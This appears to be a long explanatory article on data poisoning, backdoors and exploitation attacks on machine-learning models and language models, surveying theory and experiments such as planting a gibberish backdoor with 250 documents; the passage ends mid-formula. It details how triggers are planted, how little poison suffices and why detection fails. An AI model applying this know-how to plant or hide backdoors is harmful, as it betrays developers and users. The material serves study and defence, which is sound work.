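# Data poisoning and model exploitation attacks on AI systems: why they are cheap to mount and hard to detect

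## How AI systems learn from data, and where an attacker can reach them

Data poisoning and model exploitation are two families of attack on machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves in the way the attacker wants. In model exploitation, the attacker looks for weaknesses in a model that is already trained, usually by sending it inputs and studying its outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies such attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows.

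### From web page to chatbot

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means showing the network text and nudging the parameters so that it gets a little better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers seldom publish the text they use, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released the data, code and intermediate versions of its *Olmo 3* family of models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). An outsider can therefore follow the training of the largest, which has 32 billion parameters, from start to finish.

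Data collection starts with a web crawl, in which automated programs follow links and copy the pages they reach. The developer then filters and processes those pages. *OLMo* (2024), which covers an earlier model from the institute behind Olmo 3, lists the steps in order: filter by language, quality and content, remove duplicates, mix the sources, and split the result into tokens. The cleaned pool for Olmo 3 came to 9 trillion tokens. Anyone who can put a page online, or edit one that takes public contributions, can influence the data at this stage. Vassilev and colleagues also note that some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages, so a stranger who later buys one of those domains can change what the address serves. Deduplication would remove repeated copies of a page, but none of the listed steps checks who wrote a page or whether it is true.

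In pretraining, the first and by far the largest training stage, the 32-billion-parameter model processed 5.5 trillion tokens in about a month and a half. Two short stages followed, one heavy in mathematics, code and general knowledge, the other in long documents. Outsiders don't take part in the training runs, but the training data includes text they wrote. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison share is the fraction of all training examples or tokens that are poisoned. A thousand poisoned pages of a thousand tokens each would make up one in every 5.5 million tokens of this model's pretraining text, but a tenth of a fine-tuning set of ten million tokens.

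Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical use. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually starting with instructions paired with good answers. Preference tuning comes next. In the older method, described in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), people compare answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. A newer method adjusts the language model's parameters directly from the comparisons.

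Annotators and the compilers of public instruction datasets can reach these stages. The general public sometimes can too, because developers also infer preferences from signals such as Reddit upvotes. Part of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data is synthetic, meaning that models generated it, so whoever controls those models can also influence the data.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding, the developer needs no human judge, and an outsider could influence training only by supplying the tasks or the checking program. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, stresses that the method can only reshape attempts the model already makes. An attacker at this stage therefore has to work with what the model learned in earlier stages.

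Once the model is in use, an application's designer puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's message. Many applications also fetch outside text as they run, such as search results or entries from a company's document store. Agents, which are systems that act through tools, also read the files and web pages they open. Users can now affect the system through what NIST calls query access. Anyone who can write to a page or file that the system will read has what NIST calls resource control, and doesn't need to interact with the model directly.

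Some developers also publish their models' parameters. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, alter it and offer the altered copy to others. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) rightly distinguishes this model poisoning from data poisoning. A model poisoner controls the training procedure and distributes the finished model, while a data poisoner depends on someone else's training procedure to pick up the poisoned data.

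### What poison can do to a model

The oldest form of poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, degrades a model's overall performance. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, but Stern, Mason and Shepherd had already poisoned a spam filter in the laboratory in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004). Their filter learned how strongly each word indicated spam. The researchers added common English words to the spam in a public collection of 2,893 messages, which taught the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Precision, the proportion of flagged messages that were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1% in one configuration and from 94.5% to 84.5% in another. The filter still caught all the spam, but it also flagged more legitimate mail. Stern and colleagues did not consider the danger immediate, because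 the biggest spammers would all have had to cooperate and filters with a long history of clean mail would have changed slowly.

Four years later, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a widely used filter useless with 101 attack messages, about 1% of a training set of 10,000 or so. They point out that the attack messages were much larger than ordinary mail. In one version of the attack, 204 messages made up 2% of the mail but held about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original messages together, or about 86% of all tokens in the training set.

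A second form, targeted poisoning, leaves general performance alone and changes the model's answers on one subject. Nelson and colleagues also tested this, using the example of a contractor who wants a rival's bid sent to the spam folder. They added 300 attack messages to the training data for a 5,000-message inbox. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target message, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. For a language model, the subject might be a company or a medicine. An ordinary question on the subject is enough to set off the behaviour, so a tester has a fair chance of finding it if they think to ask about that subject.

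A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the idea for image recognition in *BadNets*. They trained a classifier of US street signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign carried a particular sticker. On images without a sticker, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They then retrained the network on Swedish signs, as a customer might after downloading it for another purpose, and the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average. They controlled the whole training process, which gave them much more power than an attacker who can only publish web pages.

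Why does such a model pass its tests? Gu and colleagues set the problem out formally. A customer receives a model with parameters Θ′ and measures its accuracy on a validation set, which is a collection of examples held back from training. The customer accepts the model if

accuracy(Θ′, validation set) ≥ a*,

where a* is the lowest score the customer will tolerate. The attacker wants a model that clears this bar and also gives a wrong output on every input x for which P(x) = 1, where P is a yes-or-no function that marks the presence of the trigger. If no example in the validation set has P(x) = 1, the score contains no information about what the model does on triggered inputs. The customer can test for as long as patience allows and learn nothing about them.

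Testers are also unlikely to find the trigger by chance. If it appears in one ordinary input in a billion, a test set of a million inputs has about a 0.1% chance of containing it, and even then it would add only one wrong answer to the model's usual mistakes. General degradation is easier to detect because it shows up in the accuracy figures that developers already watch.

Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the fraction of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model behaves as the attacker intended. A high rate means little by itself, and Fendley and colleagues pair it with clean performance (how well the model does without the trigger) and persistence (whether the behaviour outlasts further training). The attacker also has to get the trigger into the finished model's input. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature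 that require control over both training data and test inputs.

### Attacks on a finished model

Exploitation of spam filters has an equally long history. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) recalls presenting two attacks on a filter at a 2004 conference. In the first, he added random words to spam without any feedback from the filter, and 0.04% of the messages were delivered. In the second, he sent 10,000 messages to a single user, received a signal whenever one was delivered, and trained another filter on those signals to learn which words helped. The second attack worked, but cutting off the feedback was enough to stop it. The attacker gained by probing a working filter and watching its decisions, so this was exploitation, though people often call it poisoning.

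Today's attacks on finished models fall into four main groups. Misleading inputs, or adversarial examples, contain small changes, often invisible to a person, that lead the model to a wrong output. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by the attacker's goal, which in a jailbreak is unauthorized output rather than mistaken output. The paper also reports that models which accept pictures as well as text give attackers another route, because an image can get around safeguards on the text side.

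Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one run of text. NIST uses the term both when a user overrides the system prompt and when a third party hides instructions in content that the model will read. The second kind, called indirect prompt injection, is more relevant to assistants that search the web, and its victim is often the user.

In an extraction attack, the attacker queries a model to recover its training data or to copy its parameters or abilities. This theft may be the attacker's goal or, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, preparation for a later one, since an attacker who knows the parameters can mount stronger attacks.

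An attacker with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs. An attacker with white-box access also sees its parameters and, under NIST's definition, has full knowledge of the system. Grey-box access falls between the two. Limiting attackers to black-box access does not fully protect a model, because some adversarial inputs that they develop on an open-weight model also work on closed models.

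### What "cheap" and "hard to detect" mean

An attack can be cheap in one respect and expensive in another, so it helps to split the cost in three.

An attacker needs access and material. Access can come through a web page, a lapsed domain, a job as an annotator or an account with a chatbot. The material is the poison or the queries. In 2006, the amount of material needed was the main obstacle. Graham-Cumming tested a new way of poisoning a spam filter and needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 pieces of spam delivered. He concluded that such poisoning was real but either impractical or defeatable. Poisoning a language model seems to take far less material. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute have planted a backdoor using 250 documents.

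The third cost is trial runs, which accounts of cheap attacks tend to leave out. To find out whether the poison works, an attacker has to train a model on it. Ettinger and colleagues put the full training of their 32-billion-parameter model at 56 days on 1,024 processors, or about $2.75 million at rental prices. Few attackers could run tests at that scale. The rest can test on smaller models, or on fine-tuning alone, and then guess how well the results carry over. Fendley and colleagues observe that many poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, an assumption that hides part of this cost. Trial runs are much cheaper in exploitation attacks, because each one is just a query and the answer comes back at once.

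Detection also takes three forms, depending on whether the defender looks for bad data, a bad model or bad output. The published work doesn't describe detection consistently. Fendley and colleagues found that authors use "stealthiness" both for poison that is hard to spot and for poison that is merely small in amount.

Data screening means searching the training set for harmful or suspicious examples and removing them before training. A screen's recall is the share of poison it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean data it wrongly flags. Both matter at scale. For example, a false-positive rate of 1% on Olmo 3's pool would throw away about 90 billion tokens of good text. Provenance is a checkable record of where data or a model came from and who changed it. Unlike screening, it can expose tampering without anyone having to recognise the poison.

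Defenders check a trained model for a backdoor by examining its parameters or behaviour, usually without knowing the trigger. Some developers try to avoid this search by using a certified defence, a training method with a proof that a stated amount of poison cannot change a given prediction. Other defences are best judged by their results against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

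Bad output is the last chance to detect an attack, and it can be a poor one. A backdoored model produces the attacker's output only when the trigger is present. A planted falsehood looks just like what Li and colleagues class as hallucination, a confident error with no attacker behind it.

The evidence on these attacks comes from several kinds of study. Proofs establish what is possible under stated assumptions, and laboratory experiments show how a known amount of poisoned data affects a model whose training the researcher controls, but neither shows that an outsider could get that data into a training set. Measurements of the web and tests on deployed products give direct evidence of what attackers can reach and what they can achieve through queries, though testers outside the company rarely learn why an attack worked. Incident reports and surveys show that attacks happen, but they omit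 attacks that nobody noticed. The results of a defence trial apply only to the attacks that the researchers tried.

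## Theory: how little poison is enough, and what a defender can hope to find

Theorists study how much poisoned data an attacker needs as the training set grows, and whether any test could detect the effect on the model. Experiments can answer these questions only case by case. To get exact answers, theorists use models far simpler than a chatbot, and some of their proofs assume an attacker who can do things an outsider can't.

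### Trading poison for trigger strength

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, work out how much poison an attacker needs in a simple setting. The data are two clouds of points, one for each class, with the same bell-shaped spread. The attacker takes a share π of the points in one class, moves each of them a distance α in a fixed direction, and relabels them as the other class. That direction is the trigger, and α is its strength, measured in units of the data's ordinary spread along it. In an image, α would correspond to how visible the added pattern is. Since the attacker poisons only one of two equal-sized classes, the poisoned share of the whole training set is π/2.

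The model gives each point x a score and assigns the class by the score's sign:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second squares the component of x along a direction u, the model's one adjustable feature. Seddik and Seddik compare a model with fixed features to one that learns its feature. In the fixed model, β is zero and only the linear part can learn. In the other, u lines up exactly with the trigger and training also sets β. This exact alignment is an idealisation. When they let gradient descent choose u as well, with π at 10%, u reached 64% to 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger.

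With fixed features, the attacker mislabels a share π of the training points and shifts them a distance α along the trigger direction, so the model puts a weight proportional to πα on that direction. At test time, the attacker shifts an input by the same α, which changes the score by the weight times the distance, an amount proportional to πα². To keep this effect constant as π shrinks, the attacker has to increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2).

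A model that learns its feature can also use the squared term. Training makes β proportional to πα², and a triggered input has a squared feature of about α², so the trigger changes the score by an amount proportional to πα⁴. To keep this change the same size as π shrinks, α only has to grow as π^(−1/4). Without poison, β is zero, so it is the poisoned examples that cause the model to learn to detect the trigger.

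In the limit of rare poison and a strong trigger, both cases follow one formula:

attack success rate = Φ(−S + r(1 + 2S²)/S).

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and S is the distance from a class's centre to the midpoint between the classes, in units of spread. The fraction r is πα²/(πα² + 2) with fixed features and πα⁴/(πα⁴ + 4) with learned ones. If S is 1.5, the clean model is right 93.3% of the time. The attack's success rate starts at the clean model's error rate of 6.7% and can rise to 98.5% with either fixed or learned features, but the model that learns features reaches that rate with a much weaker trigger.

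The formula assumes that the trigger has no component along the line between the classes. Otherwise even a clean model would react to it, and the attacker might need no poison.

The table shows how much stronger the trigger must become when the poison share falls.

| Fall in poison share | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 4.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 100-fold | 10 times | 3.2 times |
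| 55,000-fold | 235 times | 15 times |

The last row runs from 1%, the smallest π that Seddik and Seddik tested, to one in 5.5 million, the share in the example above of a thousand poisoned pages. Nobody has checked the law at a share that small. In their tests, with π between 1% and 36%, the fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. The image benchmarks in those tests are a little less realistic than they sound, because the training points were drawn from bell-shaped distributions fitted to the images. On the distribution fitted to handwritten digits, with π at 1% and α at 1 on the paper's own scale, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with learned features and 15% with fixed ones.

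Clean accuracy barely changes in either case, because the change is proportional to π², which is negligible at small shares. The unpoisoned model is already the best possible classifier for these two clouds, so its accuracy is at a maximum, where a small change to the model has almost no effect on accuracy. Seddik and Seddik show in their appendix that accuracy on the attacked class falls in proportion to π and accuracy on the other class rises by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged to first order. This result is narrower than their conclusion that the attack leaves no first-order trace for a defender to detect. A defender who scored the classes separately could in principle notice the shift, but would need a clean model to compare against, and with S at 1.5 and π at 1% the shift is about 0.28 percentage points each way.

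### Does this explain constant poison counts?

Seddik and Seddik present their law as the theoretical counterpart of the finding by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that the number of documents needed to backdoor a language model hardly grows with its training data. The link is looser than they suggest, because feature learning weakens the dependence on poison share but does not remove it. If the attacker keeps the number of poisoned examples fixed while the clean data grow 20-fold, the poison share falls 20-fold and the trigger must be 20^(1/4), or about 2.1, times stronger. If a constant number of examples were truly enough, the trigger would not need to change.

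The same reasoning suggests a way to close the gap, although the paper does not prove it. If squaring the feature lowers the exponent from 1/2 to 1/4, a steeper feature should bring it closer to zero, and large networks can build features steeper than a square. But the model also assumes unlimited training data, so it can express the amount of poison only as a share of the data, not as a number of samples. It's also unclear what α means for text, where a phrase is either present or absent. The nearest equivalent may be how distinctive the network's internal representation of the phrase is.

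*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses a second solvable model and shows how much the results depend on the set-up. In this model, the trigger used in training can differ from the one used at test time, as it might if the attacker can edit training images freely but can only put a small sticker on a real stop sign. The model also assumes limited data, with about as many examples as input dimensions. With the test trigger fixed, attack success rises with the strength of the training trigger, peaks, and then falls. The same pattern appeared in an 18-layer image network with 5% poison. When the training trigger is very strong, the model can classify the poisoned examples easily with only a small weight on the trigger direction, and that small weight has little effect when the test trigger is weak.

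The two papers are consistent on this. In Seddik and Seddik's formulas for fixed features, the weight on the trigger direction is roughly proportional to πα/(1 + πα²/2), which also peaks, at α = √(2/π), or about 14 when π is 1%. Success keeps rising in their analysis because the test trigger grows along with the training trigger. An attacker who can't strengthen the test trigger has to find the right training strength, which depends on the poison share and the data. Finding it takes trial runs or luck, even when the attack needs little poison.

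### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A small poison budget matters more when defenders can't reliably inspect the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this is true in some cases. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can flip the decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

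They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. They give separate constructions for testers who can only query the model and for testers who can also read its parameters.

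The company can hide a backdoor from a tester limited to queries by using a digital signature, a scheme in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a possible signature and changes its answer when the signature is valid. The tester would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, and most of cryptography already makes this assumption. A tester who could read the parameters might well notice the signature check, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

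The construction that withstands testers who can read everything is stronger but applies to fewer models. It covers networks with one hidden layer whose first set of parameters consists of random numbers that training never adjusts. The company trains on the data the bank supplied, with the agreed method, and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution that contains a hidden pattern. Telling this distribution from the genuine one would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. An audit of the data would not reveal the tampering. Neither would a proof that the company had run the right program, unless the bank also controlled the source of randomness.

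Developers of large language models normally go on to train all of a network's parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature version of their backdoor can be made to survive this, but they leave open whether the white-box version would. Another weakness of the white-box version is that the attacker activates it by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can use the backdoor too.

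The larger limit is that both constructions assume an attacker who trains or modifies the model, which makes them model poisoning rather than data poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because poisoned examples tend to leave statistical traces that existing defences can pick up. The theorem is therefore a reason to distrust a model from an untrusted supplier, but it doesn't show that a few hundred poisoned documents can produce an undetectable backdoor.

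### Rebuilding the trigger rule

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, formalizes that doubt as a theorem about the task of working out the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. This task matters when the trigger is a writing style or a sentence pattern, because blocking a single phrase won't stop an attacker who knows the broader rule from producing new inputs that satisfy it.

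Call the rule V, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. Kaneko assumes that V affects training only through the labels, which for a language model are the responses paired with the inputs. The attacker prepares a set D of m examples, each an input x with its label V(x), and the training procedure turns D into a backdoored model. Now define

h(x) = 1 if the model trained on D gives the attacker's response to x, and 0 otherwise.

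If the backdoor works, h agrees with V on nearly all inputs. If the model misses a fraction ε₁ of triggers and fires on a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, the error rate of h is at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁. Training the model and then checking its output is therefore a way to learn V from m labelled examples. A defender who has m such examples of their own can run the same procedure and learn V equally well.

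If no efficient method can learn V from examples, then no efficient poisoning attack can install it, since a successful attack would be such a method. An attacker therefore can't have a rule that is easy to plant but impossible to recover. Hiding a secret key in the rule doesn't help, because the key can reach the parameters only through the labels. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit by using the model's structure and the random numbers used in training instead of the labels. The theorem also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised against the secret rule.

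Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of numbers. One rule depended on the value at a single hidden position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies reached 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all the positions using secret weights, which makes it extremely hard to learn. On that rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models scored about 50%, no better than chance. The attacker's models had memorised much of their training set but learned nothing that worked on new inputs.

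Kaneko notes that rebuilding a rule is a different task from noticing that one exists. The theorem assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, labelled as triggers. A defender with such examples already knows there is a backdoor, and defenders rarely have them. They can label inputs by running them through the suspect model and seeing which ones produce the bad response, but if the trigger is rare, ordinary inputs will hardly ever contain it. The attacker's training set contained many triggers, but the defender has no way to sample from it.

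Kaneko's experiments show a partial solution. In one, the defender started with no examples, used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, and labelled them by observing the model's responses. When the rule required one particular string or two together, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender generally needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000. However, the defender had the advantage of knowing the attacker's chosen response, which the search needed because it looked for inputs that produced that response.

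### When a trigger looks like an ordinary feature

Defenders can also look for trigger examples in the training data. Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, points that don't belong with the rest. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that this fails in general because a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and left the labels unchanged, so every altered picture was still correctly labelled "cat". The trained model then tended to classify other things as cats when they wore a hat.

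Even unaltered data can produce what most definitions would count as a backdoor. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary model answer "tennis ball". There is no principled reason for a detector to flag the hats but ignore the tennis balls, unless it relies on assumptions about what natural data or attacks look like.

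Khaddaj and colleagues review the existing defences and find such an assumption in each. Some defences rely on poisoned examples forming a separate cluster inside the network, and an attacker who knows this can design poison that blends in. Others rely on the trigger being small or simple, so they would miss the hat. A third approach relies on poisoned examples not improving accuracy on clean ones, which may not be true if their labels are correct. Even certified defences rely on common features being enough for good accuracy, but much of what a model needs to learn is rare.

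They propose their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature when the training set contains k other examples with it. The strength of the feature is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of the images in a small dataset and trained 100,000 models on random halves of it. Because measuring strength directly takes so much computation, their practical method uses an approximation, and it caught a range of standard attacks.

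The assumption that the planted feature is the strongest has some logic behind it. If a natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, so the defender would have no reason to look for the planted one first. However, even a clean dataset has a strongest feature, so the method can rank suspicious features but can't establish that anyone tampered with the data. That seems a serious limitation for web-scale text collections, where many harmless phrases reliably predict what follows.

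### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A defender can also wait to detect a backdoor until someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker picks an honest function f from a known class of functions, and then a trigger is drawn at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker must produce another function from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender then receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which it received.

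With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − dε, up to a constant factor, and never less than one half. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender therefore almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender's winning strategy is to learn a new function from a small sample of the suspect function's answers, repeat this many times, and take a majority vote on the input in question. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, most samples will miss it, and the vote will give the correct answer without the backdoor's influence. A disagreement between the vote and the suspect function exposes the trigger. Rarity helps the defender in this game because the defender receives the trigger and only has to recognise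 it. It makes detection harder for someone who tests a model on ordinary inputs and has to find the trigger by chance.

The condition is hard to meet for large networks. VC dimension generally grows with the number of parameters, and if d were a billion, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable, and that for some simple classes defence is easier than learning. With decision trees, for instance, the defender can check whether the input ends up at an unusually deep branch. For general computer circuits, there is no efficient defence if certain cryptographic tools for scrambling programs exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. That last result again assumes that the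 attacker writes the function directly, which Kaneko points out a data poisoner cannot do.

The game is least realistic in drawing the trigger at random, because real attackers choose their triggers. Christiano and colleagues need the random draw because an attacker who could pick the trigger in advance could start with a function that already had a backdoor and remove it. The defender would then have no way to tell the altered function from the original.

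### What carries over to large models

Some of these results don't depend on model size. Kaneko's reduction uses nothing about the network's design, so it applies to the largest language model as well as to a small one, as long as the attack meets its conditions. The impossibility proof by Goldwasser and colleagues also applies to large models, but in a more limited way. If its cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test can catch every backdoor in every network, because it would have to catch theirs. There could still be a test that catches most backdoors planted through web pages.

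Scaling laws are much more fragile, because their exponents depend on the details of the simplified model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) give a clear example in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, although they measure general loss of quality, not backdoors. They prove that in any smooth model trained all the way to a well-defined optimum, a small poison share ε raises the loss on clean data in proportion to ε², because small changes at an optimum have no first-order effect on the loss. The same argument explains why clean accuracy is protected in Seddik and Seddik's model. But when Halder and colleagues pretrained language models with different amounts of poison, the damage followed a non-integer power of ε that changed with model size and training length.

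They trace this to features of real training that a smooth model leaves out, chiefly rare examples that carry a lot of information and training that stops before it reaches the optimum. In one version of their own solvable model, damage grows as ε^(1/2) when data are scarce relative to the number of parameters and as ε when data are plentiful. Cutting the poison 100-fold would then reduce the damage 10-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second. Seddik and Seddik assume unlimited data, so their analysis does not cover scarce data. Halder and colleagues used larger poison shares than backdoor researchers do, and they warn that their law for language models may not hold for very small shares, the only ones most outsiders could hope to reach.

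## Experiments on pretraining: how many poisoned documents plant a backdoor

Researchers have pretrained language models with as little as one poisoned token in two million. Each result needs its own training run, so the experiments are few and the models are small. Researchers disagree mainly over whether an attack needs a certain share of the training data or a certain number of documents. If it needs a share, attackers must write more poison each time developers enlarge their datasets. Larger datasets would instead help the attacker if the number is fixed, because a bigger crawl offers more places to put the same few documents.

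When an experiment varies only the number of poisoned documents, their share of the training data rises and falls with it. To separate the effects of number and share, researchers have to change the amount of clean data while keeping the poisoned documents the same.

### The earlier view: a share of the data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In most runs, 0.1% of the tokens (100 million) were poisoned. The researchers then fine-tuned and preference-tuned every model on clean data, and compared it with an unpoisoned model trained through the same stages.

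Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks. One backdoor made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat its own prompt (which may contain confidential instructions), and a third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack had no trigger and tried to change which of two products the model favored, or which claim about a simple fact it treated as true. All but the harmful-request backdoor still had a measurable effect after the clean training. When that backdoor's trigger was present, the poisoned models often gave incoherent answers but were no less safe than the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern.

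The gibberish attack was the strongest, working on up to 100% of prompts, so the researchers used it to look for the smallest share of poisoned training data that was still effective. Poisoning 0.01% of the data worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%. The effect was still clear at 0.001% (one million tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens).

Zhang and colleagues report these results as shares of the training data, but they trained every model on the same amount of data and could equally have reported counts. The choice affects extrapolation to larger datasets. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, so a share of 0.001% would be 55 million tokens, while a fixed count would still be one million.

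### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues tested whether planting a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which gives roughly the best model for a fixed computing budget. These datasets ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, making eight combinations of model and dataset. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset and used three random seeds for each setup to allow for chance, training 72 models in total.

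The backdoor again produced gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues scored it by perplexity, which measures how improbable a piece of text is. If pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the tokens before it, then for n tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Fluent writing has a lower perplexity than random characters. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text had visibly degraded by then.

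The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250, where the average rise at the end of training was above 200. Charts that Anthropic published with the study show that with 250 documents, the three larger models finished with rises of roughly 400 to 520, but the smallest reached only about 240. With 500 documents the four curves were nearly identical, so those runs better support the claim that size makes no difference.

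The charts also indicate when the backdoor appeared. Perplexity started to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, and after about 150 to 250 in the smallest model. The runs with 100 documents may have fallen only a little short of planting a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested no amounts between 100 and 250, so 250 documents were enough but may not be the minimum.

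The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion tokens. The attack still worked despite this 22-fold drop, which is hard to explain if poisoning requires a fixed minimum share of the data. The 420,000 tokens also fall between the 100,000 at which Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect and the million at which they saw one. The two studies therefore roughly agree on gibberish when compared in absolute amounts, although Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison in a different format and measured its effect after further training.

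The larger models were trained on more clean data, which might dilute the poison, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, which might offset the dilution. The runs with half and double the data separate these effects by keeping model size fixed. They show no dilution either, but they cover only a fourfold range of data. Over the wider range, Souly and colleagues increased model and dataset size together, at 20 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model was pretrained on about 170 tokens per parameter, far above that ratio.

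### A second behaviour

Because gibberish is an unusually crude target, Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. To save computing, they started from a publicly released, half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining with poison mixed in. They varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%, but attack success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

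The arrangement of the poisoned examples made some difference. Models learn in batches, which are groups of examples processed before each adjustment of the parameters. When a batch contained a lot of poison, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of adjustments matters as well as the number of examples, but they didn't test this directly.

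In another test, they started from versions of Pythia that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches, and gave each a few batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. All three reached a high success rate after four batches. The amount of earlier clean training hardly mattered, which again suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. But four batches of 1,024 contain about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. In these experiments, the number needed stayed nearly constant for a given behaviour and arrangement of poison, and 250 is the figure for one such case.

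The poisoning was also hard to detect with ordinary tests. A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard benchmarks.

### Why more clean data might not help

A rough calculation shows how the count could matter in one setting and the share in another. Suppose each poisoned document strengthens a backdoor by an amount g, and each clean document weakens it by a small fraction λ. With n poisoned documents spread evenly among N clean ones, the strength at the end of training is about

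g·n·(1 − e^(−λN))/(λN).

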